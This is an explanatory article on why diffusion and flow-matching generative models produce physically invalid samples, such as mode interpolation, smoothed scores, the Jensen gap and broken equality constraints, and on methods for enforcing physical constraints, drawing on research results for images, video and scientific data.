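# Physically impossible outputs from diffusion models and methods for constraining them

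## How diffusion models generate samples and what makes one physically impossible

A diffusion model is a generative model, a neural network that learns from examples and then produces new ones like them. It makes each sample by starting from random noise and removing that noise in many small steps. The method became famous for images, and researchers now also use it to generate video, weather forecasts, molecules, crystal structures and solutions to the equations of fluid flow. In scientific uses, samples must be physically possible as well as look plausible. Two atoms cannot occupy the same place, for example, and water cannot appear from nowhere in a real flow. Yet diffusion models do produce such outputs, and nothing in the standard training procedure forbids them. *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* (Liang, Sun and Samaddar, 2025) points out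 that generative models can imitate complicated data very closely and still often break the constraints that physical laws impose.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

The usual recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a clean sample x₀, which to the computer is just a long list of numbers: pixel brightnesses, atom coordinates, pressures on a grid. The forward process buries it in Gaussian noise (independent random numbers from a bell curve) over T steps. Nobody has to simulate the steps one by one, because a formula jumps straight to step t:

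xₜ = αₜ x₀ + σₜ ε

Here ε is noise of variance one. As t grows, the signal scale αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and the noise scale σₜ rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1, with αₜ² + σₜ² = 1 throughout. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and increased the variance added per step from 0.0001 to 0.02. Under this schedule, about 0.6% of the original signal's amplitude remains at the end, so the last state is effectively noise.

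Training runs this in miniature, over and over. The program draws a clean sample, a random step t and some noise ε, mixes them into xₜ, and has the network guess the noise. The loss is the squared error of the guess, averaged over all these draws:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network with weights θ. That is the whole objective. It adds up errors number by number, and no term in it refers to light, mass, energy or the size of an atom. Whatever physics the model picks up, it picks up from the examples.

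Many different clean samples could have led to the same noisy xₜ, and the network has no way to tell which one did. The guess that minimises squared error in that situation is the average over all of them. Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling therefore gives the *denoised estimate*:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜ ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / αₜ ≈ E[x₀ | xₜ]

The denoiser's estimate of the clean sample is the mean of all clean samples compatible with xₜ, weighted by their probability given xₜ. At high noise, this mean is a blur of much of the dataset, and it approaches a single sample near the end of the process. Because it is an average, it can break a rule that every sample in the average satisfies. This discrepancy is called the Jensen gap.

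The denoised estimate is also a route to the *score*, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, written ∇ log pₜ(xₜ). The score points in the direction in which noisy data become more probable. Tweedie's formula links the two:

∇ log pₜ(xₜ) = (αₜ E[x₀ | xₜ] − xₜ) / σₜ²

*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) traces Tweedie's formula to a 1956 paper by Herbert Robbins, who credited the example to Tweedie. The short proof starts from the density of noisy data, which is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each shrunken clean sample αₜx₀. The gradient of each bump pulls towards its centre with a strength of 1/σₜ² per unit of distance. Dividing by the total density weights each pull by the probability that its clean sample was the source, and the weighted pulls add up to the formula. Training a denoiser is therefore equivalent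 to learning the score.

A network can output the noise, the clean sample x₀ or the score, and simple algebra converts one into another. The choice still affects the results somewhat. Ho and colleagues got worse images in early experiments when the network predicted x₀ directly. But *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models* (Bastek, Sun and Kochmann, 2024), which adds a physics term to the loss, reports that predicting x₀ left smaller violations of the governing equations than predicting the noise or the step mean.

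Generation then runs the process backwards:

1. Draw x_T from pure noise.
2. Run the network on the current state xₜ to get the denoised estimate x̂₀ and the implied noise ε̂ = (xₜ − αₜx̂₀)/σₜ.
3. Mix them again at the next lower noise level: xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁ x̂₀ + σₜ₋₁ ε̂.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

This is the deterministic version, known as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), and it can skip most of the steps. The original sampler of Ho and colleagues replaces part of ε̂ with fresh random noise at every step except the last. With a perfect score and fine enough steps, both versions give the same distribution of states at each noise level. At each step, the sample moves a little towards the current x̂₀ and the model then estimates x̂₀ again, so coarse structure settles early and detail late.

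### Flow matching and latent diffusion

Flow matching also generates samples, but it does so by learning a velocity. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to predict the direction and speed at which a point should move at each moment on its way from noise to data. Generation then solves the differential equation dx/ds = v(x, s) from s = 0 (noise) to s = 1 (data). In the most common variant, the training path is a straight line, xₛ = (1 − s) ε + s x₀, up to a small amount of residual noise, and the network regresses on the velocity x₀ − ε. As with denoising, many lines cross at any one point, so the network learns the average velocity there, and the paths it follows bend. The velocity also gives a denoised estimate, xₛ + (1 − s) v(xₛ, s), which is where a sample would end up if its velocity stayed the same. Diffusion paths are a special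 case of flow matching. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as descriptions of one evolving probability distribution, and most methods for enforcing constraints carry over from one to the other with small changes.

Latent diffusion, which Rombach and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs the same algorithm on compressed codes instead of on the data itself. The codes come from an autoencoder, which is trained separately and has two networks: an encoder that compresses each data item into a code and a decoder that expands it back. The diffusion model generates new codes, and the decoder turns them into images or fields. This saves a great deal of computation, but physical quantities exist only after decoding, so any check on them has to go through the decoder. In *Predict-Project-Renoise*, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026) constrain a global weather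 model called Appa so that the generated weather at noon matches a given observation. Each atmospheric state has 1440 × 721 × 71 values, on the order of 10⁸, and the constraint has to go through a decoder with 170 million parameters.

### What a constraint is

A physical requirement becomes usable once it is written as a *constraint function* c(x), which is zero when the sample x meets the requirement and grows with the violation. The *feasible set* is all the samples with c(x) = 0. *Efficient Diffusion Models under Nonconvex Equality and Inequality Constraints via Landing* (Jeon, Muehlebach and Tao, 2026) defines its feasible set with equality constraints h(x) = 0 and inequality constraints g(x) ≤ 0. Both kinds can be combined into a single function by summing the squares of every h(x) and every max(0, g(x)), where max(0, g(x)) is zero whenever the inequality holds.

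**A fixed total mass.** If a closed channel of four cells holds 10 units of water, its state must satisfy h(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 10 = 0. The state (1, 2, 3, 4) is feasible, but (1.1, 2, 3, 4) is not, because it contains 0.1 units too much water. In *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching*, Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues (2025) classify global mass conservation as a linear equality, with an integral in place of the sum. If the conserved quantity is a nonlinear function of the field, as energy often is, the equality is nonlinear.

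A minimum distance d_min between atoms can be written as the constraint g = d_min − ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ ≤ 0 for every pair of atoms at positions rᵢ and rⱼ. If d_min is 1 ångström, a pair 0.7 ångströms apart violates the constraint by 0.3 ångströms, and a pair 5 ångströms apart satisfies it.

Bastek and colleagues study Darcy flow, the slow seepage of fluid through a porous material. Their model generates two 64 × 64 images, one of the material's permeability K and one of the pressure p. Fluid moves at velocity −K∇p, and the net outflow at each point must equal whatever a source injects there. To test a sample, a program replaces the derivatives in this equation with differences between neighbouring pixels. The imbalance at each pixel is called the *residual*, and the mean of its absolute values is the sample's score. In one dimension, with uniform material and no source, the equation reduces to pᵢ₋₁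 − 2pᵢ + pᵢ₊₁ = 0. Pressures of 1, 2 and 3 satisfy this equation, while 1, 2 and 3.1 leave a residual of 0.1. A zero residual shows only that a sample satisfies the pixel version of the equation. Bastek and colleagues used the same difference scheme to make the training data and to check the output. If the schemes had differed, a mismatch between the two approximations could have been mistaken for a model error.

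All of these constraints apply to clean samples. If the channel state (1, 2, 3, 4) is noised with α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, its total drops from 10 to 8 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, even though the clean sample satisfies the constraint. A noisy state that breaks the rule may still lead to a valid result, so Utkarsh and colleagues require the constraint to hold only in the finished sample. Many methods therefore apply their checks to x̂₀ instead of xₜ.

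A *hard constraint* is a condition that every output must meet, exactly or to a stated tolerance. A *soft constraint* penalizes violations but still allows them. Equality constraints need a tolerance because computers round numbers and solvers stop before reaching an exact solution. A feasibility rate is hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance used. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe accept c(x) up to 4 × 10⁻⁴ in their tests on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic waves, and up to 4 × 10⁻⁶ on two-dimensional toy data.

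Landing in the feasible set is still only half the goal. Usually the user also wants the model's own distribution, minus the impossible part. This is the *constrained distribution*:

p_C(x) ∝ p(x) if c(x) = 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model produces a ring-shaped molecule 50% of the time, a chain 20% of the time and an impossible tangle the remaining 30%. The constrained distribution keeps the 5:2 ratio of rings to chains, so about 71% of its molecules are rings and 29% are chains. A repair program that turned every tangle into a chain would output only valid molecules, but half of them would be chains instead of 29%. Rejection sampling, which generates samples freely and discards the invalid ones, gives the right proportions by construction. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe use it, with a small tolerance and a final refinement, to build the reference answer for their toy problems. Sampling directly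 from the constrained distribution would require adding a term to the score for the chance that the finished sample is feasible.

### Validity, resemblance and accuracy

People who call a generated sample "realistic" may mean that it satisfies the constraint, resembles the training data, or correctly answers the question asked. A sample can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose the training records for the earlier channel with 10 units of water contain only gentle slopes, with neighbouring cells never more than 1 unit apart. Today a gate fails, and the true state an hour later is (7, 1, 1, 1). A forecast counts as accurate if every cell is within 0.2 of the true value.

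| Generated state | Total | Satisfies the mass constraint | Resembles the records | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 7 | 10 | yes | no | no |
| 2.5, 2.6, 2.7, 2.6 | 10.4 | no | yes | no |
| 7.1, 1.1, 1, 1 | 10.2 | no | no | yes |

A sample can score well on accuracy or on resemblance to valid records and still fail to conserve water, because those measures allow small errors and a conservation law must hold exactly. A perfect copy of the truth would conserve water, as would a perfect imitation of valid records.

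Bastek and colleagues ran an experiment that shows the difference between validity and resemblance to the data. The data were 10,000 points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the constraint was to lie on the circle. A standard diffusion model spread its samples all the way round but placed them slightly off the circle. A model trained on the constraint alone put its samples almost exactly on the circle, but all at a single spot. This failure is visible only when many samples are viewed together, because resemblance is a property of the distribution and each sample looks valid on its own. In *Physics vs Distributions*, Baldan, Guardone and Liu (2025) say the two goals often conflict during optimisation, and report that adding physical constraints to a generative model often makes it match the data less well.

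*Physical validity* here means only that a sample passes a stated list of physical checks. A sample is physically impossible if it fails a check that every real system passes, however good it looks. Accuracy is a separate matter, and it applies only when there is a correct answer to compare against, as there is for a weather forecast or for how a drug molecule sits in a protein. A request for new crystal structures has no single correct answer. Where accuracy does apply, a sample can pass every physical check and still be a wrong prediction.

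### Where a constraint can enter

Researchers classify the remedies in different ways. *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (2026) distinguishes physics-informed training, guidance and constrained sampling, while Jeon and colleagues list projection, changes of coordinates, and penalty or barrier terms. The remedies can also be grouped by which of four stages the constraint acts at. When designing the model, the developer can choose coordinates or an architecture that can express only feasible samples. During training, the developer can add a term to the loss that penalises violations. At each sampling step, the sampler can move the current state, or its denoised estimate, towards the feasible set. After sampling, a separate program can check the finished sample and discard or repair it if it fails.

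## Why models trained on valid data produce invalid samples

A diffusion model trained only on valid examples can still generate invalid ones. If the network had learned the score of the true data distribution exactly and the sampler took small enough steps, sampling would reproduce that distribution and the samples would be valid. Every invalid sample therefore results from an approximation in training or sampling. These approximations cause errors in different ways, and more data or a larger network helps with some but has little effect on others.

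### Mode interpolation

Data often come in separate clusters, called modes, with nothing valid in between. A square on a chessboard holds a bishop or a knight, never a blend. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) shows that diffusion models can generate samples in these gaps, which it calls *mode interpolation*. Its simplest training data were 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves, centred at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Of the 100 million numbers the trained model generated, some fell between the clusters, where there were no training examples and the true distribution has almost no probability. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 made stray samples much rarer in the widened gap. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

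Models trained on valid data can produce invalid samples because the exact score changes too sharply between training points for the network to fit well. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) works out in full an example with just two training points, −1 and +1. If the noise has variance t and the signal keeps its original scale, the exact denoised estimate at position x is tanh(x/t). At t = 0.01, it rises from −0.76 at x = −0.01 to +0.76 at x = +0.01. The network gets almost no training examples in this region, because the midpoint is ten standard deviations of noise away from either training point, so it learns a gentler slope. A sample that drifts into the middle is then pulled too weakly toward either point and may still be there when denoising ends.

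The true score for Gaussian clusters has a formula, so Aithal and colleagues could compare it with the score their network learned. The learned score was too smooth between the clusters, mainly in the last 20 or so of the 1,000 denoising steps. When they ran the same sampler with the true score instead, it no longer produced interpolated samples, which fall between the clusters. For these toy data, at least, the error in the learned score caused the interpolated samples, not the sampler.

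Aithal and colleagues then tested images. In their Simple Shapes data, each image has one column for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon, and each shape appears with probability one half. No training image repeats a shape, but about 5% of the generated images did. This rule stands in for a physical law, and a program can check it. Averaging pixels would give a grey smear, so the interpolation must happen in the network's internal representation. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of that representation, in which the two-square images sit between images with a high square and images with a low one. Such maps distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the control run. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands also produced hands with missing or extra fingers, but nobody knows the true score for hands, so interpolation remains a hypothesis in that case.

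The denoised estimate of an ordinary sample settles late in sampling, while that of a sample caught between modes keeps changing. Aithal and colleagues measured the variance of this estimate over a window of steps and discarded the samples with the highest values. This removed 95% of the invalid shape images and kept 95% of the valid ones. On about 130 hand images that they labelled themselves, it removed 80% of the invalid images and kept 81% of the valid ones.

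*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results with the same detector. Discarding 10% of samples removed only 18% of the invalid images on the same kind of shapes data. On hands it removed 9%, which is no better than discarding at random. The original result on shapes also implies discarding about a tenth of the samples, so the two findings conflict. Triaridis and colleagues sampled in 25 steps instead of 1,000, which leaves far fewer estimates to compare and may explain the difference. Until someone resolves the conflict, the detector is hard to rely on with fast samplers.

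### Score smoothing and leaked probability

If smoothing causes the strays, then more smoothing should cause more of them. Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, checked this on one-dimensional clusters. They smoothed the learned score in two ways, by penalising large network weights and by cutting the training set, and both put more samples into the gaps. They also proved a lower bound on the model's density at a point x outside the data, at distance δ from the nearest valid point:

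p_θ(x) ≥ C exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

C is the model's lowest density on the valid set, S is the score's largest magnitude near that set, and L is the score's Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which it changes with position. A smoother score has a smaller L, which raises the bound.

As stated, though, the bound does not show that smoothness matters. S already limits the score along the whole path from the valid point to x, so exp(−Sδ) is a stronger bound and does not depend on L. The proof also yields a more useful bound. If the path starts at a peak of the density, where the score is zero, the S term is zero and the density at x is at least exp(−Lδ²/2) times the peak. For example, two clusters one unit apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, have a true density at the midpoint of about 4 × 10⁻²² of the peak. If the learned score's rate of change never exceeded 40, the learned density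 there would be at least exp(−5), or about 0.7%, of the peak. Because this is only a lower bound, a score that changes sharply allows the gap between clusters to be nearly empty but does not guarantee it.

*Score sharpening* tries to restore steep changes in the score. Bhosale and colleagues add a training penalty that grows when the score changes too slowly. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (Chandran, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) subtracts a multiple of the score's second derivative during sampling, without changing training. Triaridis and colleagues use a classifier that picks the most likely class at every step and pushes the sample towards it.

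| Method | Data | Invalid before | Invalid after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhosale and colleagues | Shapes | 29.5% | 3.0% | 90% |
| Bhosale and colleagues | Playing cards | 22.4% | 2.3% | 90% |
| Bhosale and colleagues | Chessboards | 71% | 56% | 21% |
| Chandran and colleagues | Shapes | 6.0% | 2.1% | 65% |
| Triaridis and colleagues | Shapes, one kind per image | not given | not given | 74% |
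| Triaridis and colleagues | Hands | not given | not given | 45% |

The starting rates for shapes differ partly because Bhosale and colleagues also count missing and misplaced shapes. Sharpening works to some extent, which is good evidence for the smoothing account, but the chessboard results suggest that the account has limits. There are at least 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and more than half of the generated boards remained illegal.

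### What smoothing is good for

Chen shows that if a sampler uses the exact score of the training set, rather than the score of the distribution the set came from, every sample ends on a training point, so the model has memorised its data. In the two-point example, a smoothed score matches the exact one near the training points at −1 and +1 and is a straight line between. If the straight part spans −0.5 to 0.5 at some point in sampling, a sample then at 0.2 finishes at 0.4, whereas the exact score would have sent it to +1. Chen also shows that when the training points lie along a line in a higher-dimensional space, smoothing spreads samples along that line but still brings them back onto it.

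A sample of 0.4 is valid if −1 and +1 are two temperatures, but invalid if they code for the left-handed and right-handed forms of a molecule. The training points are the same in both cases, so the network cannot learn from them whether the values in between are impossible or just missing from the data. Triaridis and colleagues make the same point about images of people, where blending two skin tones gives a plausible person but blending two finger positions may give a sixth finger. Their method therefore sharpens only between classes that someone has chosen beforehand.

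Sharpening everywhere left the share of good images unchanged in the shapes test of Chandran and colleagues. Invalid images fell by 3.9 percentage points, but blank images rose by 4.0, from 1.3% to 5.3%, because the correction pushed samples out of the gap without bringing them to a valid image. Chandran and colleagues call the correction destructive and think it is a poor fit for designing new proteins, where the uncertain regions are the interesting ones. However, sharpening does not necessarily make a model copy its training data. Out of 190,000 generated chessboards, Bhosale and colleagues counted 77,421 from their sharpened model that were legal and absent from the training data, compared with 60,842 from the standard model. About half of that gain came from having the network learn its noise variance, before they added the sharpening penalty. When they made the penalty too strong, errors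 rose again.

### Equality constraints and zero volume

Mode interpolation requires a gap between clusters of data, but an exact equality constraint leads to invalid samples even when the data form one connected cluster, because the set of valid states has no volume. A circle, for example, has no area, and the states of a four-cell channel that hold exactly 10 units of water lie in a three-dimensional slice of a four-dimensional space. If a model's errors spread its samples over the full space, however thinly, the probability that a sample lands exactly on the slice is zero.

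Suppose an excellent model of the channel predicts each cell with a random error of standard deviation 0.01. The errors in the total then have a standard deviation of 0.02. If a checker accepts totals within 0.001 of 10, about 4% of samples pass. If a sample had to meet ten such constraints with independent errors, about one in 10¹⁴ would pass. An inequality is much easier to satisfy. If two atoms must be at least 1 ångström apart and are typically 1.5 ångströms apart, an error of 0.01 ångströms doesn't violate the constraint.

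Derivatives magnify small errors. If noise with standard deviation 0.001 is added to every value of a pressure field on a grid with 64 cells per unit of length, the change is invisible in a plot. But a second derivative combines three neighbouring values and divides by the square of the grid spacing, so its noise has a standard deviation of about 0.001 × √6 × 64², or 10. Baldan and colleagues encountered this problem with flow matching, where the usual training path for images leaves noise of 0.001 in the finished sample. This noise limits how small the residual of the governing equation can be.

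Keegan and Ruthotto (2026), in *Manifold-Aware Perturbations for Constrained Generative Modeling*, treat invalid samples as a mathematical limit of generative models on equality-constrained data. They perturb the training data in a way that respects the constraint, so that the data fill the whole space and the model can learn an ordinary density. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) notes that even if a developer discards every infeasible training example, a model of finite size may still miss its target rate of valid samples.

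### Averages of valid samples

The denoised estimate is an average of possible clean samples, so it can be invalid even when every one of those samples is valid. For example, if the data lie on the unit circle, the residual R(x) = ‖x‖² − 1 is zero at every valid point. If a noisy state is equally likely to have come from (1, 0) or (−1, 0), the denoised estimate is their mean, (0, 0), which is the centre of the circle and has a residual of −1.

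The same thing holds for any spread of points on the circle. Write m for the mean E[x₀ | xₜ]. The average squared length of a random vector equals the squared length of its mean plus its total variance:

E[‖x₀‖² | xₜ] = ‖m‖² + V

Every clean sample has length 1, so the left side is 1, and rearranging gives

R(m) = ‖m‖² − 1 = −V

The residual of the estimate is exactly minus the variance of the clean samples around it. For the two opposite points, V is 1. For two points only 0.2 radians apart, it is about 0.01. The *Jensen gap* is the general form of this difference:

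R(E[x₀ | xₜ]) − E[R(x₀) | xₜ]

When all the data are valid, the second term is zero and the gap is simply the residual of the denoised estimate. Bien, Darouich and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Distributional Bias in Physics-Informed Generative Models*, derive it for any smooth residual by expanding R around the mean. The first-order term averages to zero, which leaves

R(m) ≈ −½ tr(H Σ)

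with H the matrix of second derivatives of R and Σ the covariance of the compatible clean samples. For a linear constraint such as fixed total mass, H is zero and the average is valid too. A curved constraint opens a gap as soon as the samples spread out, except in special cases where the contributions cancel. Inequalities can fail in the same way. If one arrangement puts atom A at 0 and atom B at 2 ångströms, and another swaps them, the average puts both atoms at 1.

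None of this harms an ordinary sampler with an accurate score and many steps, because the set of compatible samples shrinks as the noise falls. But the finished sample is a denoised estimate taken at the last noise level, so it averages over whatever compatible samples remain there. A sampler that went from pure noise to a finished sample in a single step would return the centre of the circle every time.

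The gap does the most harm to methods that impose physics on the denoised estimate partway through sampling. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2025), in *Physics-Informed Distillation of Diffusion Models for PDE-Constrained Generation*, isolated the effect using data whose exact score they knew, which ruled out training error. Each sample had one free coordinate and one that had to equal −1 or +1. They steered the sampler by applying the constraint to the denoised estimate, then compared the sampler's direction with the correct one. The errors peaked at intermediate noise levels and faded towards the end. The finished samples were correct in the free coordinate but missed the constraint in the other. Zhang and colleagues avoid the mismatch by training a second network on finished samples. Bien and colleagues caution that errors from limited data, capacity and training would remain even without the averaging.

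### Linked outputs with separate errors

A physical law often relates two parts of a sample. For example, the height of the sun determines the length of a shadow. The training loss has no term for this relationship. If the law is y = x, one prediction might be 0.1 too high in both quantities, while another is 0.1 too high in x and 0.1 too low in y. Both have a squared error of 0.02, but only the second breaks the law, because its x and y differ by 0.2.

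*Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model learns rules linking features of an image, using small synthetic pictures of a sun, a pole and its shadow. In the training images, the sun and the shadow were always on opposite sides of the pole, and the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow lay on one straight line. Only one of about 2,000 generated images broke the first rule. The model learned the second only roughly, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit, and only ten images met the rule to within 1%. The same measurement on the training images gave an R² close to 1, so measurement error does not explain the difference. For a rule linking the sizes of two circles, the R² was lower, at 0.57.

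Han and colleagues also prove that a certain two-layer network keeps a constant error on a rule linking two patches of an image, however long it trains. This network processes each patch with its own neurons, so nothing in one patch can influence the output for the other. Practical image networks mix information across the whole picture and could in principle represent the rule exactly, so the experiments are better evidence about them than the proof is.

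The Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual quality score for generated images, may miss such failures because it compares only the means and covariances of image features. Han and colleagues construct two distributions that have different relations between x and y but an FID of exactly zero.

### Errors that feed back

Each denoising step starts from the output of the last, so an early mistake becomes part of the input to later steps. The problem grows when finished samples are fed back into the model, as when a weather model builds a long forecast from short ones. If the channel model adds 0.01 units of water per forecast step, a tenth of a percent, the channel holds 11 units instead of 10 after 100 steps. Nothing corrects the total, because each forecast step starts from the previous state as if it were correct. As the states move away from the training data, the individual steps are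 likely to become less accurate as well.

A model's outputs can also be used to train later models. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on their grid of 25 clusters, trained a second model on its output, and repeated the process. By generation 20, the clusters had almost merged into one. On the shapes dataset, the share of invalid images started at about 5% and grew roughly exponentially. Filtering each generation's output with the variance detector slowed the deterioration.

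Retraining a model on its own outputs can reduce invalid samples if a reliable checker filters those outputs first. Bhosale and colleagues started with 90,000 images of playing cards, generated 15,000 more, added only those that a program had confirmed as valid, and retrained from scratch. Over six rounds, the share of invalid images fell from 8.0% to 1.1%. The training set grew each round, so some of the improvement may come from its size alone.

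### What more data and larger models change

More data should reduce mode interpolation because it gives the network more examples from the regions where the score changes steeply. Results from Bhosale and colleagues support this. When they trained on a quarter of the shapes data, 90% of the generated images were invalid, compared with 57% for half the data and 30% for the full set. A larger network can also fit a steeper score. But Chen points out that models with a large capacity relative to their training set tend to memorise, so enlarging the network without adding data may produce fewer invalid samples but more copies of the training data.

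The effect of extra sampling steps is less certain. Aithal and colleagues found fewer invalid samples with more steps. Bhosale and colleagues found no pattern when generating chessboards with 50 to 250 steps, and 62% to 70% of the boards were illegal across that range.

Better models violate exact equality constraints by smaller amounts, but their chance of satisfying them exactly remains zero. If the channel model's errors fell tenfold, the share of samples within 0.001 of the correct total would rise from 4% to 38%. That may be enough for a user with a loose tolerance, but not for one who needs mass conserved to rounding error. Smaller errors also delay the drift in a long forecast but do not stop it.

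Improving the network does not shrink the Jensen gap at a given noise level, because even a perfect network would output the same average. The gap shrinks only as the noise decreases.

Precise relationships between features of an image, such as the sun and a shadow, are the least settled case. Han and colleagues found that the R² for the sun and shadow rose from 0.19 to 0.85 between 200 and 400 passes through the data, then stayed there up to 4,000. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 40,000 images made no clear difference, nor did increasing the network from 14 million to 130 million parameters. The images and networks were small by current standards, so the plateau may not hold at a larger scale.

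## Physical errors in generated images and video

Han and colleagues could measure the shadows in their toy images because a program could locate the sun, the pole and the shadow exactly. A photorealistic image has no labels for the objects in it, so anyone checking it has to recover positions, angles or speeds from the pixels and find a relation between them that would hold in any real scene.

### Kinds of error

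*WorldModelBench* (2025) scores generated videos on five physical laws: objects do not move without a force, solids keep their shape, liquids flow naturally, objects do not pass through one another, and objects do not float when gravity should pull them down. Generated output can also contain errors in anatomy, shadows and perspective, even in a single image.

| Error | Example | What a program could measure |
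|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | A hand with six fingers | Number and proportions of body parts |
| Shadows and reflections | Posts whose shadows imply two suns | Whether lines from objects to their shadows share a point |
| Perspective | Floorboards that recede in different directions | Whether images of parallel lines share a point |
| Object permanence | A ball that vanishes in plain view | Number of objects in each frame |
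| Contact | A cup that sinks into a table | Overlap between solid objects |
| Gravity | A thrown ball that stops in mid-air | Change in falling speed between frames |
| Conservation of matter | A glass that fills while the jug stays full | Volumes before and after |

Some of these errors are not strictly impossible. Some people have six fingers, so a six-fingered hand is an error mainly because it doesn't resemble the training data, and the mode interpolation described earlier may be the cause. A cup in mid-air might hang from a thread too thin to see. Perspective errors are harder to explain by something hidden from view.

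### Testing an image with straight lines

A simple camera at the origin, looking along the Z axis, maps a point (X, Y, Z) to the image position (X/Z, Y/Z). A straight edge that starts at (X₀, Y₀, Z₀) and runs in direction (a, b, c) consists of the points (X₀ + sa, Y₀ + sb, Z₀ + sc). If c is not zero, the images of these points approach (a/c, b/c) as s grows. This limit doesn't depend on the starting point, so all edges with the same direction approach the same image point, called their *vanishing point*. If c is zero, the edges are parallel to the image plane and stay parallel in the picture.

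Suppose two rails and the top of a fence run straight away from the camera. The rails are one unit below the camera, with one rail a unit to its left and the other a unit to its right. The fence top is one unit above the camera and two units to its right. In the image, these are the lines y = x, y = −x and y = x/2, which all meet at (0, 0). If a generated fence follows y = x/2 + 0.1 instead, it misses the point where the rails meet by about 0.09. That distance can be used as a constraint function. The test needs at least three lines because any two non-parallel lines meet somewhere.

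Shadows allow a similar test. Light travels in straight lines, so a lamp, the top of a post and the tip of the post's shadow lie on one line in space and therefore on one line in the image. The lines drawn this way for three posts must all pass through the image of the lamp, even if it falls outside the frame. For the sun, they must pass through the vanishing point of its rays. In a flat mirror, the lines joining objects to their reflections are all perpendicular to the glass, so they share a vanishing point too. In practice, it is difficult to choose matching points. Soft shadow edges, lens distortion or a second lamp can make a real photograph appear to fail.

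Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, considered drawing such lines by hand too slow for large collections, so they trained classifiers to tell real from generated images by their geometry. They first captioned real photographs and had four diffusion models generate images from those captions. An ordinary classifier given the pixels identified 97% of indoor images correctly. The researchers then kept the hard cases, including 5,756 of 315,000 generated indoor images that this classifier had classified as real.

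Three classifiers were tested on the hard cases without access to the pixels. One received the outlines of objects and shadows, another the straight line segments, and the third a map of the directions implied by the horizon and vanishing points. Their AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random generated image as more likely to be generated than a random real one, ranged from 0.72 to 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5. Images that looked real pixel by pixel therefore still differed from photographs in their geometry. But the AUC doesn't measure how often generated images contain geometric errors, because a classifier could also succeed if generated rooms tend to have different layouts that break no rule of perspective. The image generators are also several years old.

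### Laws or similar cases

Testing a video model at speeds outside its training data can show whether it learned a physical law or copied a pattern, because the law still holds at those speeds. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated two-dimensional scenes of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in an arc. Each model received the first three frames and generated the rest. A program then tracked the coloured pixels and compared each ball's velocity with the simulator's.

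A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average velocity error of 0.012 for a rolling ball whose size and speed were within the training range. This was close to the 0.010 obtained by measuring the real simulator videos in the same way. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data did not steadily reduce the error there. A model with 90 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

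To see what the models did instead of following the law, Kang and colleagues trained one on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4.0), then started it with a ball at an intermediate speed. The generated ball's speed tended to drift towards one of the two training ranges, though no force acted on it. This is roughly the opposite of mode interpolation, because the model avoids in-between values that are physically possible. When the gap in the training speeds was smaller, the model interpolated correctly for most speeds.

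Another model was trained only on videos of red balls and blue squares. When given frames showing a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square immediately after those frames, and it likewise turned red squares into balls. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. Similar tests with other pairs of attributes showed that the models were most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, velocity and then shape. The models seem to have matched each new case to a similar training video.

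The models did better at recombining familiar objects than at handling cases outside their training range. Kang and colleagues built scenes from four of eight object types, which gives 70 combinations, and tested a larger model on ten combinations absent from its training data. Human raters judged 67% of its videos physically implausible when it was trained on six combinations, and 10% when it was trained on 60. Each added combination also brought 100,000 more videos, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. The largest model had only 456 million parameters, so the failure outside the training range may not carry over to far larger models trained on real video.

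*PhysWeep* (2026) tests the copying hypothesis on public video generators by varying a physical quantity and measuring the result. One generator, LTX-Video, made 110 attempts at a pendulum outside the familiar range, and only one clip passed the checks for inclusion. When almost every clip fails these checks, the test can't show whether the model would have followed the physical law or copied a familiar case.

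### Benchmarks from 2026

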